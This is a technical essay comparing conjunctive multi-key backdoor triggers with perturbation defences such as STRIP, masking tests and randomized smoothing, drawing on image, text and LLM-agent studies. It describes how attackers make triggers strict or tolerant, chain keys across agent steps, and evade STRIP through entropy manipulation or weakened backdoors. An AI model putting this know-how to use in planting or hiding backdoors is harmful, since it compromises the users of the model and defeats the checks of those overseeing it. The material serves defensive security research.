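# Conjunctive backdoor triggers and input perturbation defences: fragile or robust?

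## What a conjunctive trigger is and how perturbation could affect it

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes the most common method, in which the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples, labels them with the answer the attacker wants, and leaves the rest of the data alone. Its example is an image classifier that assigns the label "0" to any picture with a black square in the bottom right corner.

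Many backdoor triggers have more than one part, or key. A trigger is conjunctive if the attacker meant it to fire only when all its keys are present. Its order, written k, is the number of keys. For example, a company might download a spam filter from a dishonest supplier. The filter sorts mail correctly, except that it delivers any message containing both "harvest" and "violin" to the inbox, even if the message is an obvious fraud. The two words are the keys, so k = 2. Keys need not be words. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, paired a word in a question with a red patch in the accompanying image, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combined a rare token with a minimum input length.

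*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) points out that "multi-trigger" covers both models with several separate triggers and models in which several components jointly form one condition. Only the second kind has a conjunctive trigger. In the first kind, if any one of five words can activate the backdoor, an input containing all five will still activate it after four are deleted.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the full trigger that produce the planted behaviour. The false triggered rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the full trigger that produce it anyway. For the spam filter, the FTR covers both messages with one of the two words and messages with neither, and the rate can be very different for these two groups.

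Attackers use several keys mainly to reduce accidental activations, because a backdoor that ordinary users keep setting off soon attracts attention. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports accidental activation rates for three language models on 5,000 general-purpose queries. The rates were 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers, 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word triggers, and 0.1% for five-word triggers, while the ASR stayed above 94%. If a single word misfires on 1% of queries and words occur independently, a pair should misfire on about one query in 10,000, but the measured rate is closer to one in 400. Perhaps the words tend to occur together, or perhaps the models sometimes fire on only one of them.

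### What the attacker specifies and what the model learns

An attacker can only give a neural network an AND rule indirectly, by supplying examples, and training finds some rule that fits them. In a strict conjunction the model needs every key, while in a tolerant conjunction some subset of the keys is enough. Examples meant to teach a strict conjunction may still produce a tolerant one.

Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained only on clean and fully triggered examples may activate its backdoor when only one key appears, because nothing in that data penalises responding to a single key. Their remedy is to add negative samples, which are training examples that contain only some of the keys and carry the normal answer. With k keys there are 2^k − 2 partial combinations (2 for two keys, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten), so covering them all quickly becomes laborious.

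lancopku's *SOS*, an attack on text classifiers, aims for a backdoor that fires if and only if all n trigger words occur. Whether a given model meets this aim has to be tested. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports an attack success rate of 99.23% for the trigger "tell me seriously" and 20.94% for "seriously" alone, so part of the trigger sometimes worked, but much less often than the whole. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that the number of trigger tokens a backdoor needs varies from model to model. Training on every combination of conditions may not be enough to make a model require all of them. The training data in *MetaBackdoor* included all four combinations of token present or absent and input long or short, but the token could still dominate the weaker length signal until the sampling changed.

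The presence of every trigger word may also be a poor predictor of whether the backdoor activates. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that a model trained on the trigger "James Bond" responded much less to "Bond James", which contains both words, and still responded at a reduced rate to "Jim Bond". Shuffling words could therefore stop that trigger from working, while replacing one with a near-synonym might not.

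### Disruption and detection

Li and colleagues note that even a user who takes a whole model from an attacker still controls what happens to an input before the model receives it. The user can blend an image with another, add noise to it, delete words from a text or paraphrase it. Any such change is a perturbation, and a defender can use it in two ways.

Disruption means perturbing the input so that the backdoor doesn't fire, whether or not anyone notices the trigger. Detection means recognising that an input carries a trigger. Either can easily happen without the other. If the company's mail system randomly deletes "violin" from a fraudulent message, the filter sends the message to the spam folder, but nobody learns that the filter has a backdoor, and the supplier can try again. A detector can also expose a trigger that every perturbation fails to disrupt.

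Perturbation-based detectors use one of two opposite signs. An invariance test flags inputs whose output changes too little under perturbation. The standard example is STRIP, which originally blended images. It relies on the trigger forcing the same output however the rest of the input changes. A sensitivity test flags inputs whose output changes too much when a small part of the input is removed. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) proposes a sensitivity test for text. The test masks random words, compares the model's output each time with its outputs on a handful of known examples, and flags inputs for which this comparison varies widely.

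Both tests rely on the trigger dominating the input, but one works when the perturbation misses the trigger and the other when it hits it. On film reviews carrying a trigger made of several co-occurring words, an adapted version of STRIP let 87.56% of the poisoned inputs through, while the masking test let none through. This gap should not be attributed to the conjunction, because STRIP also missed 87.44% when the trigger was a rare word. It did badly with both triggers in a setting with very little reference data.

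### How often a conjunction survives

The case for thinking conjunctions fragile is a short calculation. Suppose a perturbation destroys each key independently with probability p. One key survives with probability 1 − p. A strict conjunction needs all k keys, so it survives with probability

(1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.1, that is 0.90 for one key, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, give the same expression for dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen inputs or internal values to zero. They proved that when an effect is a product of k variables, each of which contributes nothing once zeroed, dropout on the inputs shrinks the effect's average size by exactly this factor. In one experiment, which resembles a planted trigger, they added k random features to a document-classification dataset, along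 with an extra class that was the right answer whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell as the rule required more features, from 0.375 for one to 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three.

A defender can apply the formula by making many perturbed copies of an input and taking a majority vote over the model's answers, which is the idea behind randomized smoothing. At p = 0.1, a strict six-key trigger survives in 53% of copies and a seven-key trigger in 48%, so the vote turns against the trigger from k = 7 onwards. The margin at seven keys is thin, and with a hundred copies chance could easily reverse the result. At ten keys, only about 35 copies in a hundred would still carry a working trigger. This reasoning assumes that the model gives the same answer for all the other copies. If its answers for those copies are spread across many classes, the backdoor can win with less than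 half the votes.

All of this holds only for strict conjunctions. If the perturbation destroys each key with probability 0.3, a strict five-key trigger survives with probability 0.7^5, or 0.17. A trigger that needs only three of its five keys survives with probability 0.84, which is the sum of the probabilities that three, four or five keys remain (0.31, 0.36 and 0.17).

| Rule the model learned | Survival at p = 0.1 | Survival at p = 0.3 |
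|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All of five keys | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| All of ten keys | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Any three of five keys | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The tolerant five-key trigger survives perturbation better than even the single-key trigger because it can still fire when some of its keys are lost. The number of keys alone is therefore a poor guide to fragility. Two attackers can specify the same five words and end up with backdoors at opposite ends of the table, depending on what each model learned. A defender who knew the specification but not the learned rule could not tell which row applied. Raising p lowers the values in every row, but it also removes more legitimate content and reduces the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

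### The attacker's dilemma and the ways out of it

These numbers suggest a dilemma for the attacker. Perturbation either breaks the trigger or leaves it working, in which case the model gives the same output across perturbed copies of the input and an invariance test can detect that abnormal stability.

The dilemma has a gap in the middle. A strict four-key trigger at p = 0.1 survives in 66% of copies. It wins the majority vote, yet a third of the copies disagree, and plenty of honest borderline inputs may wobble as much. A sensitivity test is the natural tool for that region, and *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* includes a proof of how it squeezes the attacker. The setting is deliberately simple: an input of n words, one of them the trigger, with one word masked at random. With probability 1/n the mask hits the trigger and the output falls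 back to normal; otherwise the planted output stays. Call the gap between those two outputs, on the test's own scale, G. The standard deviation of the result is then G·√(n − 1)/n, and to keep it below the detection threshold γ the attacker needs

G ≤ γ·n/√(n − 1).

A backdoor needs a large gap to be effective but a small one to go undetected. The limit is about 4.6γ for a 20-word input and about 10γ for a 100-word input, so longer inputs give the attacker more room.

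The theorem covers one trigger word, but the arithmetic extends to a strict conjunction. With k keys, the mask hits one of them with probability k/n, and the limit becomes γ·n/√(k(n − k)). For four keys in 20 words, that is 2.5γ, a little over half the limit for a single key. Requiring every key therefore makes the trigger easier to catch this way. Masking a single word would not affect a tolerant trigger that can spare any one key, so the test would have to remove several words at once to expose it.

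An attacker can escape the dilemma in at least three ways. One is to use a key that the perturbation does not change. Replacing words one for one with a mask symbol preserves a text's length, so a length condition like the one in *MetaBackdoor* still holds. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) spreads its keys over time in an agent, a model that acts in an environment step by step. The first key is in the user's instruction, and the later ones are distinctive tokens in what the agent observes. A defender who perturbs only the instruction can disrupt only the first key, so the chain survives with probability 1 − p however many keys follow.

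A trigger can also survive more often than the formula predicts if its keys tend to be lost together, because the formula assumes independent losses. If five keys sit in one sentence and the defender drops whole sentences with probability 0.1, the trigger survives with probability 0.90, not 0.59. Without independence, p only tells us that the survival probability lies between max(0, 1 − kp) and 1 − p. At p = 0.1, the range is 0.5 to 0.9 for five keys and 0 to 0.9 for ten, and the second range is too wide to be much use as a prediction. Independence is especially doubtful when the defender blends an image with another one, because blending weakens every part of the image at once.

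Last, an adaptive attacker who knows the defence can train against it, either by including perturbed triggers in the training data so that the model learns to tolerate them, or by penalising outputs that look unusually stable. A more tolerant trigger produces more false activations, but the increase may be small. Suppose each key appears by chance in 1% of benign inputs, independently of the others. A single-key trigger then misfires once in 100 inputs, and a trigger that needs any three of five keys misfires about once in 100,000. A trigger that needs all five misfires once in ten billion, which is rarer than most attackers need. On this arithmetic, the three-of-five trigger is both stealthier than the single key and more likely to survive perturbation, although real words cluster by topic and real models rarely learn such a clean threshold.

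### Measuring an AND inside a model

Whether a network has learned a strict conjunction is something an analyst can in principle measure. The tool is the AND interaction, also called the Harsanyi dividend after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in a 1963 paper on cooperative games. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, apply it to neural networks. Let v(T) be the model's output score when only the parts of the input in the set T are left and the rest are masked. For a set S of input parts, the interaction is

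I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The alternating signs cancel everything that smaller subsets explain, leaving only the effect that needs all of S together. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) illustrate this effect in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* with the phrase "raining cats and dogs". The four words together push a language model towards the meaning "heavy rain", and masking any one of them removes the push.

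For two keys a and b, the interaction is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither). In the spam filter, a positive score means "inbox" and a negative one means "spam". A fraudulent message scores −3 with neither key, −3 with either key alone and +5 with both. The interaction is 5 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 8, which is the whole effect of the trigger. If either key alone were enough to raise the score to +5, the interaction would be 5 − 5 − 5 − 3 = −8. If each key added 4 points independently, it would be zero.

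With more keys, the interactions distinguish strict rules from tolerant ones. If the score is 1 when the backdoor fires and 0 when it does not, a strict five-key trigger has exactly one interaction, of order five and size 1. The any-three-of-five rule has sixteen: ten of order three with size 1, five of order four with size −3, and one of order five with size 6. Random deletion multiplies the average contribution of each order-k interaction by (1 − p)^k, so at p = 0.3 the sixteen terms sum to 10 × 0.343 − 15 × 0.240 + 6 × 0.168 = 0.84, which is the survival probability in the table. A single high-order interaction can therefore shrink fast under deletion while the trigger hardly weakens.

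A result in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) appears to directly support the claim that conjunctions are fragile. The paper proves that if random noise of variance σ² affects the network's output on every masked version of an input, the measured interaction of order k has noise of variance 2^k·σ². That is 32 times the original variance for five keys and 1,024 times for ten. The variance grows this way because an order-k interaction combines 2^k separate outputs, and their variances add up if their errors are independent.

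But that noise is in the output, and it inflates the error of a measurement. The backdoor needs only one output to fire, the one for the input with all the keys, and the noise there still has variance σ². Suppose the spam filter has a strict five-key trigger with the same scores, −3 without the full trigger and +5 with it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The triggered message clears zero by five standard deviations and reaches the inbox practically every time. An analyst trying to measure the interaction, whose true value is 8, gets an error with a standard deviation of about 5.7, which rises to 32 for ten keys. If anything, this result favours the attacker, because the trigger is reliable but hard to measure. It has no bearing on what happens when a defender deletes words or adds noise to an image.

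A related theorem does concern noise in the input. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, added small Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input variables. Write τ for the size of change that would erase a variable altogether, and U for the strength of the interaction. They found that the average effect stays at U while its variance is

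U²·((1 + (σ/τ)²)^k − 1),

which grows exponentially with the order. At σ/τ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10% of the effect for one variable, 23% for five and 32% for ten. This is real evidence that higher-order interactions wobble more when the input does, and measurements on trained networks showed the same trend. It falls well short of disarming a trigger, since the average effect does not shrink at all and a backdoor with a wide margin can absorb a wobble of a third. The formula also keeps only the simplest term of the network's response and sets aside noise large enough to erase a variable, which is exactly what word deletion does. And the networks were ordinary classifiers of images and tabular data, with no planted triggers, so nobody had trained them to hold a conjunction steady.

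## Image blending: STRIP and triggers that also depend on the image's class

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", is the image-blending invariance test mentioned in the previous section. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed it for a user who has received an image classifier from another party. The user can run the model and has a small set of clean images, but has never seen the trigger or the poisoned training data.

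For each incoming image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the image and superimpose on each one a clean image drawn at random.
2. Run the model on every blend. Each run gives a probability y_i for each of the M classes.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H_n = −Σ y_i · log2(y_i), summed over the classes.
4. Average the results: H = (1/N) · Σ H_n, summed over the N blends.
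5. Flag the image if H is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. It is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class, and it peaks at log2(M) bits when the model spreads the probability evenly over M classes. For ten classes, the maximum is 3.32 bits.

The user sets the threshold using only clean images, whose entropies under the same procedure roughly follow a normal distribution. The user chooses a false rejection rate, the share of clean images the detector may wrongly flag, and calculates the threshold from the distribution. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The false acceptance rate, the share of triggered images the detector misses, then depends on how low those images' entropies are.

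In the paper's introductory example, the attacker stamps a small square on 600 training images of handwritten digits and labels them all "7". When the user blends a clean 8 with other digits, the model's predictions vary. If the 8 carries the square, the model classifies every blend as a 7.

STRIP's score averages the entropy of the predictions for each blend, so it doesn't quite measure whether those predictions agree. If the model confidently classifies one blend as a 5 and another as a 3, both predictions have near-zero entropy, and so does their average. A clean image gets a high score only if blending makes the individual predictions uncertain. This may be why STRIP had its narrowest margins on digits, where the average entropy of clean images was only about 0.2 bits.

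### Results on single triggers

Gao and colleagues tested three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). For each trigger they used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with N = 100. These are the results at a false rejection rate of 1%:

| Dataset and trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
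|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, image-sized heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports an overall false acceptance rate below 1%, but the rate for the MNIST square was higher. STRIP let through 37 of those 2,000 images, and lowering the rate to 0.75% would require a false rejection rate of 3%. On CIFAR10, the entropies of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small trigger, the lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.029, and the highest for a triggered image was below 0.00000001. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough to separate the two groups, and the check added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds the model took for its ordinary prediction.

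Making the trigger fainter or larger did not help the attacker much. Gao and colleagues varied the small CIFAR10 trigger from 50% to 90% transparency and set the false rejection rate at 0.5%. STRIP missed no triggered images up to 80% transparency and 0.10% at 90%, where the trigger was almost invisible. They also covered the whole image with a Hello Kitty picture at 70% transparency. STRIP still separated triggered from clean images perfectly, though narrowly, since the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024 and the lowest clean entropy was 0.0035. Using ten separate triggers for the same label, any one of which was enough, gave the attacker no advantage either.

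Even STRIP's few misses may overstate the danger, because in a supplementary test the backdoor failed on most of the triggered images that STRIP accepted.

### How often a trigger has to survive

Blending rarely disables these triggers. An opaque patch looks the same and sits in the same place in every blended copy. Blending dims the patch, but the model has been trained so that the patch overrides everything else in the image, so the dimmed patch alone is usually enough to activate the backdoor.

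A rough calculation shows how often a trigger must survive blending for STRIP to detect it. Suppose the model is completely certain when the trigger fires, and as unsure as on an average clean image when blending breaks it. If the trigger breaks in a share q of the blended copies, the image's score is q times the clean average. For the small CIFAR10 trigger, the threshold is 0.28 and the clean average is 0.97, so STRIP misses the image once q exceeds 0.28/0.97, or 29%. The corresponding figures are 15% for GTSRB and 13% for the MNIST square.

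A strict conjunction could reach those levels with only a few keys. At p = 0.1, the survival formula implies that a two-key trigger fails in 19% of copies, enough to escape on GTSRB and MNIST, and a four-key trigger in 34%, enough to escape on CIFAR10 too. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that blending destroys each key independently, which is unlikely. Still, a trigger that breaks easily under perturbation has an advantage against an invariance test like STRIP, which uses the blends only to compute a score. The model's actual answer comes from the original image, where every key is intact and the backdoor fires as usual.

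### The image's class as a second key

Gao and colleagues tested one trigger that was a true conjunction. In a source-class-specific backdoor, the trigger requires both a patch and an image from a class that the attacker has chosen. The attacker cannot give an arbitrary image the required class by stamping something onto it, but can choose an image that already belongs to that class.

Their CIFAR10 model was meant to classify a patched aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog or frog as "horse", but not a patched ship or truck. To train it, the attacker needs negative samples, which here are patched ships and trucks with their correct labels. The ordinary training data already contains the other partial combination, source-class images without the patch.

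The model learned the rule fairly well. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of patched images from the seven source classes, compared with 19.7% of patched ships and 12.4% of patched trucks. The patch alone still had some effect, so the conjunction was not perfectly strict. Accuracy on clean images was 85.56%, slightly below the 87% of the ordinary backdoored models.

Blending leaves the patch recognisable but obscures the class, because a cat superimposed on a truck is no longer clearly a cat. The model has learned to respond to the patch on cats but not on trucks, and the blend falls between the two. Its predictions become less certain, and the average entropy moves towards that of a clean image.

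Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers under their assumptions. The entropy distributions of clean and triggered images looked different, and images with extremely low entropy were more likely to carry the trigger. A defender who had some triggered images could study these differences offline and might find a way to separate the groups. But STRIP is meant for defenders who have only clean images, and a threshold set from those does not separate the groups. The paper gives no false acceptance rate for this test, so it is hard to tell how badly STRIP failed.

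The test was also mild. Seven of the ten classes were source classes, so if the user draws evenly from all ten, about 70% of the blends add another image on which the patch is supposed to work. Another 10% add a horse, which pushes the model towards the attacker's answer, and only 20% add a ship or truck. If only those last blends broke the trigger, q would be 0.2 and STRIP would still catch most triggered images. The concession suggests that blending breaks the trigger more often than that, presumably because a mixture of two source classes doesn't clearly belong to either. With a single source class, 80% of the blends would add an image from a class on which the patch should do nothing, and the trigger would probably be much harder to detect.

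Gao and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker might not use a class-dependent trigger. An attacker who wants to cause errors on particular inputs can often use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error in an untampered model. And in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model on their own data, an attacker may be unable to alter the other parties' classes. Neither reason applies well to the supplier of a whole model, who controls all the training data and may want a backdoor that passes checks like STRIP.

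### Other triggers with more than one part

A related attack makes the wrong answer depend on the image's class. In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) trained an MNIST model to read every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. STRIP scored 0.457, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The trigger works on every digit, and the class determines only which wrong answer the model gives. Blending obscures which digit is underneath, so the model has no single wrong answer to repeat.

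Fu and colleagues built a detector that easily caught the same trigger. It pastes central regions of the suspect image into clean images, pastes central regions of clean images into the suspect image, and also adds noise. It needed 30 clean images and scored 0.938. Two of its pasting measures separated clean from triggered digits only when the regions were large, probably because a large region contains both the digit and the trigger, whereas blending obscures the digit in every copy. So making a trigger depend on the image's class does not by itself hide it from perturbation tests.

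In the same study, STRIP did well against triggers with several visible pieces. It scored 0.937 for four pixels, one in each corner, and 0.959 for two pixels, one in the centre and one in the upper left corner. These scores may not show that STRIP handles conjunctions, because the models may not have learned strict ones. STRIP scored only 0.782 for a trigger consisting of the central pixel alone, perhaps because the strokes of the blended digits often cover the centre. If the two-pixel model had needed both pixels, losing the central one would have broken its trigger too, and STRIP should have done about as badly. Its much higher score suggests that the corner pixel was often enough, although the models were trained separately, so the comparison is only suggestive. This explanation fits the warning by Huang and colleagues that a model trained without partial triggers may respond to one key.

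In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into a network's structure instead of training it in, using a trigger spread over nearly every pixel. The backdoor fires when enough pixel values, after rescaling and rounding, are even numbers. In their illustration, 900 of 1,000 pixels must be even, so the trigger still works if a tenth of the pixels are wrong. Creating the trigger changes no pixel's original value by more than 1. Blending should make each pixel even or odd more or less at random, leaving about 500 even pixels, give or take 16. That is far below the 900 needed, so the trigger would essentially never survive. Consistent with this, STRIP produced very similar entropies for images with and without the trigger, though Ma and colleagues compared only 20 images.

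### Training against the entropy test

The attacker can also make an ordinary patch behave less consistently under blending. Gao and colleagues tested this themselves, calling it entropy manipulation. They added blended, triggered images with random labels to a CIFAR10 model's training data, so that its predictions would vary unpredictably when STRIP blended a triggered image. At first the attack seemed to work, because the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar and the patch still succeeded on 99.95% of unblended images, down from 100%. Accuracy on clean images was 86.61%.

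The manipulation failed in another way, because it also raised the entropies of clean images. They were always above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, whereas the ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger averaged 1.11. They also no longer followed a normal distribution. The clean entropies were abnormal on GTSRB too. The model seems to have learned to guess on any blended image, with or without the trigger. A user who looked at the clean entropies while setting the threshold would notice that something was wrong. They could then reject the model, but they could not keep it and filter out the images that carry the trigger.

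Gao and colleagues count this as a success for STRIP, which is fair for this particular attack. However, in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) used training to equalise the two entropy distributions on MNIST while keeping them close to the original model's. This lowered clean accuracy by 1.76 percentage points (99.12% to 97.36%) and attack success by 4.81 points (99.97% to 95.16%), so the model made three times as many errors on clean digits. A user who knew what accuracy to expect on MNIST might become suspicious, but on a harder task the same loss could easily pass for ordinary variation.

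An attacker can also evade STRIP by giving up most of the attack's reliability. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) started with ordinary backdoored models and trained them further on triggered images with correct labels, until the trigger worked on only a small share of images. STRIP detected the original backdoors, whether the trigger was a patch or a faint pattern blended into the image, but missed the weakened versions. The weakened triggers quickly stopped working as the perturbation grew stronger, so predictions for triggered images varied about as much as those for clean images.

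In effect, the patch is now only one of several conditions for activating the backdoor. The image must also have whatever features distinguish the few on which the trigger still works. An attacker who supplied the model and kept a copy does not need to know what those features are, because they can test many images in private and submit one that succeeds. It is less clear how practical this is. Riaz and Yu's main evidence is that triggered images needed fewer steps of computer-guided adjustment to reach the attacker's answer on a weakened model than on a clean one. That shows some remaining bias towards the answer, but an attacker who has to adjust each image is already doing most of the work of making an ordinary adversarial example.

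### STRIP in evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In most recent tests, STRIP still catches conspicuous patches but does much worse with triggers that blending dilutes. In *NCCR* (2025), its detection scores for patches were 0.99 on CIFAR10 and 0.98 on GTSRB, compared with between 0.63 and 0.74 for a faint blended pattern, a striped signal and a simulated reflection. Each of these three triggers is a single pattern spread across the image, so the number of keys cannot explain the difference. *3S-Attack* (2025) used a trigger made from features that the model already associates with an ordinary class, and found no threshold that reliably separated triggered from clean images. Blending probably damages such a trigger about as much as it damages the rest of the image.

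Results outside image classification are similarly uneven:

- For speaker recognition, *STEP* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 90% over seven attacks. STRIP was nearly perfect on sounds added to the recording in the same way each time, but scored about 76% on its two worst attacks.
- For segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) combined the entropies of all the pixels into one score per image. It found the test ineffective on 250 clean and 250 triggered images.
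- For agents that operate software by looking at the screen, *IDEA* (2026) found that STRIP flagged 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% with any other kind. It wrongly flagged 1.1% of clean steps.

With text, the perturbation can meet a trigger condition that the original input did not. STRIP worked against the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* only when the text it added pushed the input past the required length.

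One of these failures has a fairly simple remedy, which is to compare the model's internal representations instead of its outputs. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested STRIP on world models, which predict how an environment will change so that a planner can choose what to do. When the test compared the planner's actions, it detected a patch trigger with an AUROC of 1.00, but scored only 0.72 for a faint trigger added across the image, because blending had washed out the trigger's effect on the actions. When the test compared the model's internal representations of the blends, the score for the faint trigger rose to 1.00, because the trigger had left a consistent trace inside the model even where it no longer controlled the behaviour.

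This suggests that a defender with access to the model's internals may be able to detect a trigger even after blending has disrupted it. It is unclear whether this would also work for a patch that depends on the image's class. The patch should leave a trace in every blend, but so would any conspicuous object in a clean image, so the detector would need a way to tell them apart.

### Conditional triggers in the TrojAI programme

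*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers conditional triggers. It is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year programme on detecting backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme built 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them with backdoors, and the image models included three kinds of conditional trigger. A class-conditional trigger works only on images of a chosen class, a spatial one only in a certain part of the image, and a spectral one only in a certain colour. For the class condition, the programme's evaluators often put the patch on images of other classes during training and kept the correct labels, as Gao and colleagues had done.

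Blending should affect these conditions differently. It doesn't move anything in the image, so a location condition should still be met in every copy. But it mixes colours, so a patch that has to be red might stop working when the user blends it with a blue sky. The class condition is probably the most fragile of the three, for the reasons given above. An attacker who expected STRIP would therefore gain more from a class or colour condition than from a location condition.

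Most of TrojAI's work was on a different task, deciding whether a model has a backdoor without waiting for a triggered input. One common approach was trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes the model misbehave. In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and 2021, the best such detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those scores cover all the models in a round, so they don't measure how well the detectors handled conditional triggers.

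The programme also tested ways to reject individual inputs. SRI, a research institute, trained a network to compare a model's internal activations for a suspect image with those for 300 clean reference images. The training data came from 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and included up to 20 triggered images per model. On a separate set of models, the attack success rate was 20% when the network rejected suspicious images and 7% when it corrected the activations instead. For the backdoored models, correction also kept accuracy on clean images higher, at 96% against 84%.

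This resembles the setup in which Gao and colleagues thought STRIP might still work, where the defender has triggered images to learn from. Here, though, the triggered images come from other models, which a defender can build without knowing the real attacker's trigger. Success against a class-conditional trigger depends on whether the training models contain similar triggers, and the published success rates combine class-conditional triggers with other types.

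## Randomized smoothing: what the certificates cover

Unlike STRIP, randomized smoothing uses the majority vote over the perturbed copies as its prediction. The model that classifies the copies is the base classifier, and together with the vote it forms the smoothed classifier. Researchers developed the method to defend against adversarial examples. Its main attraction is its certificate, a proof that no change of up to a stated size can alter the prediction.

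The proof works because random perturbation often turns two similar inputs into the same copy, and the base classifier must give identical copies the same label. The votes for the two inputs can therefore differ only through copies that one input produces more often than the other. If there are few of these and the vote isn't close, both inputs get the same prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so it holds even if the classifier contains a backdoor.

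An input's certified radius is the largest change for which the proof holds. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. Defenders estimate the vote from a finite sample of copies, so a certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability between 0.1% and 5%.

### Deleting words at random

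The calculation is simplest for text. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths a classifier by running it on many copies of a sequence, with each element, such as a word or a byte, deleted independently with probability p. Suppose an attacker adds k trigger words to a message. In any given copy, the deletion removes all of them with probability p^k, leaving a random selection of the original words, as if the attacker had never touched the message. The attacker can influence only the other copies, a share of 1 − p^k.

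Write P(c) for the probability that the base classifier puts a random copy of the clean message in class c, and P′(c) for the same probability with the trigger added. Let Q(c) be the probability for copies in which at least one trigger word is left. Then

P′(c) = p^k · P(c) + (1 − p^k) · Q(c).

Since Q(c) lies between 0 and 1, the trigger can shift the probability of any class by at most 1 − p^k. The clean message's class c is certain to keep its majority if

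P(c) − (1 − p^k) > 1/2.

Suppose the company with the spam filter deletes 90% of the words in each copy, and the filter labels 95% of a clean message's copies "spam". Five trigger words can shift that share by at most 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percentage points, so at least 54% of the copies are still labelled "spam". Six words can shift it by up to 47 points, which could leave only 48%, less than a majority. The prediction is certified for up to five words. This limit also holds if the attacker replaces or removes words. If the attacker can only add them, the equation gives the slightly tighter bound P′(c) ≥ p^k · P(c), which certifies the prediction for up to six.

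In practice the company sees a message only after any trigger is in it, but the same argument works from the received message back to the original. Suppose the filter labels 95% of the copies of a received message "inbox", and an attacker added 21 of the message's words. About 11% of the copies would contain none of those words. Only 5% of all copies get a different label, so more than half of the trigger-free copies must also be labelled "inbox". The filter would therefore have delivered the message without the trigger too.

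For a clean message, the deletion rate p limits the number of added words k that the certificate can cover. Even if the classifier labels every copy "spam", the guarantee requires p^k to exceed one half. Deleting 90% of the words can therefore certify at most six added words, and certifying ten requires deleting more than 93%.

### Why the guarantee and the trigger weaken together

A strict conjunction can influence only the copies in which every key survives. If partial triggers have no effect at all, the shift is at most the survival probability from the first section, (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.9, the two bounds are equal for one word and then move in opposite directions:

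| Trigger words | Largest shift the certificate must allow for | Largest shift by a strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.0000000001 |

The guarantee weakens as k grows because it has to hold for every possible base classifier, including one in which any single trigger word activates the backdoor. Adding words makes that kind of trigger harder to erase, since only one has to survive, but it makes a strict trigger, which needs every word, easier to break. A strict ten-word trigger is well outside the certificate, yet it would survive intact in only one copy in ten billion.

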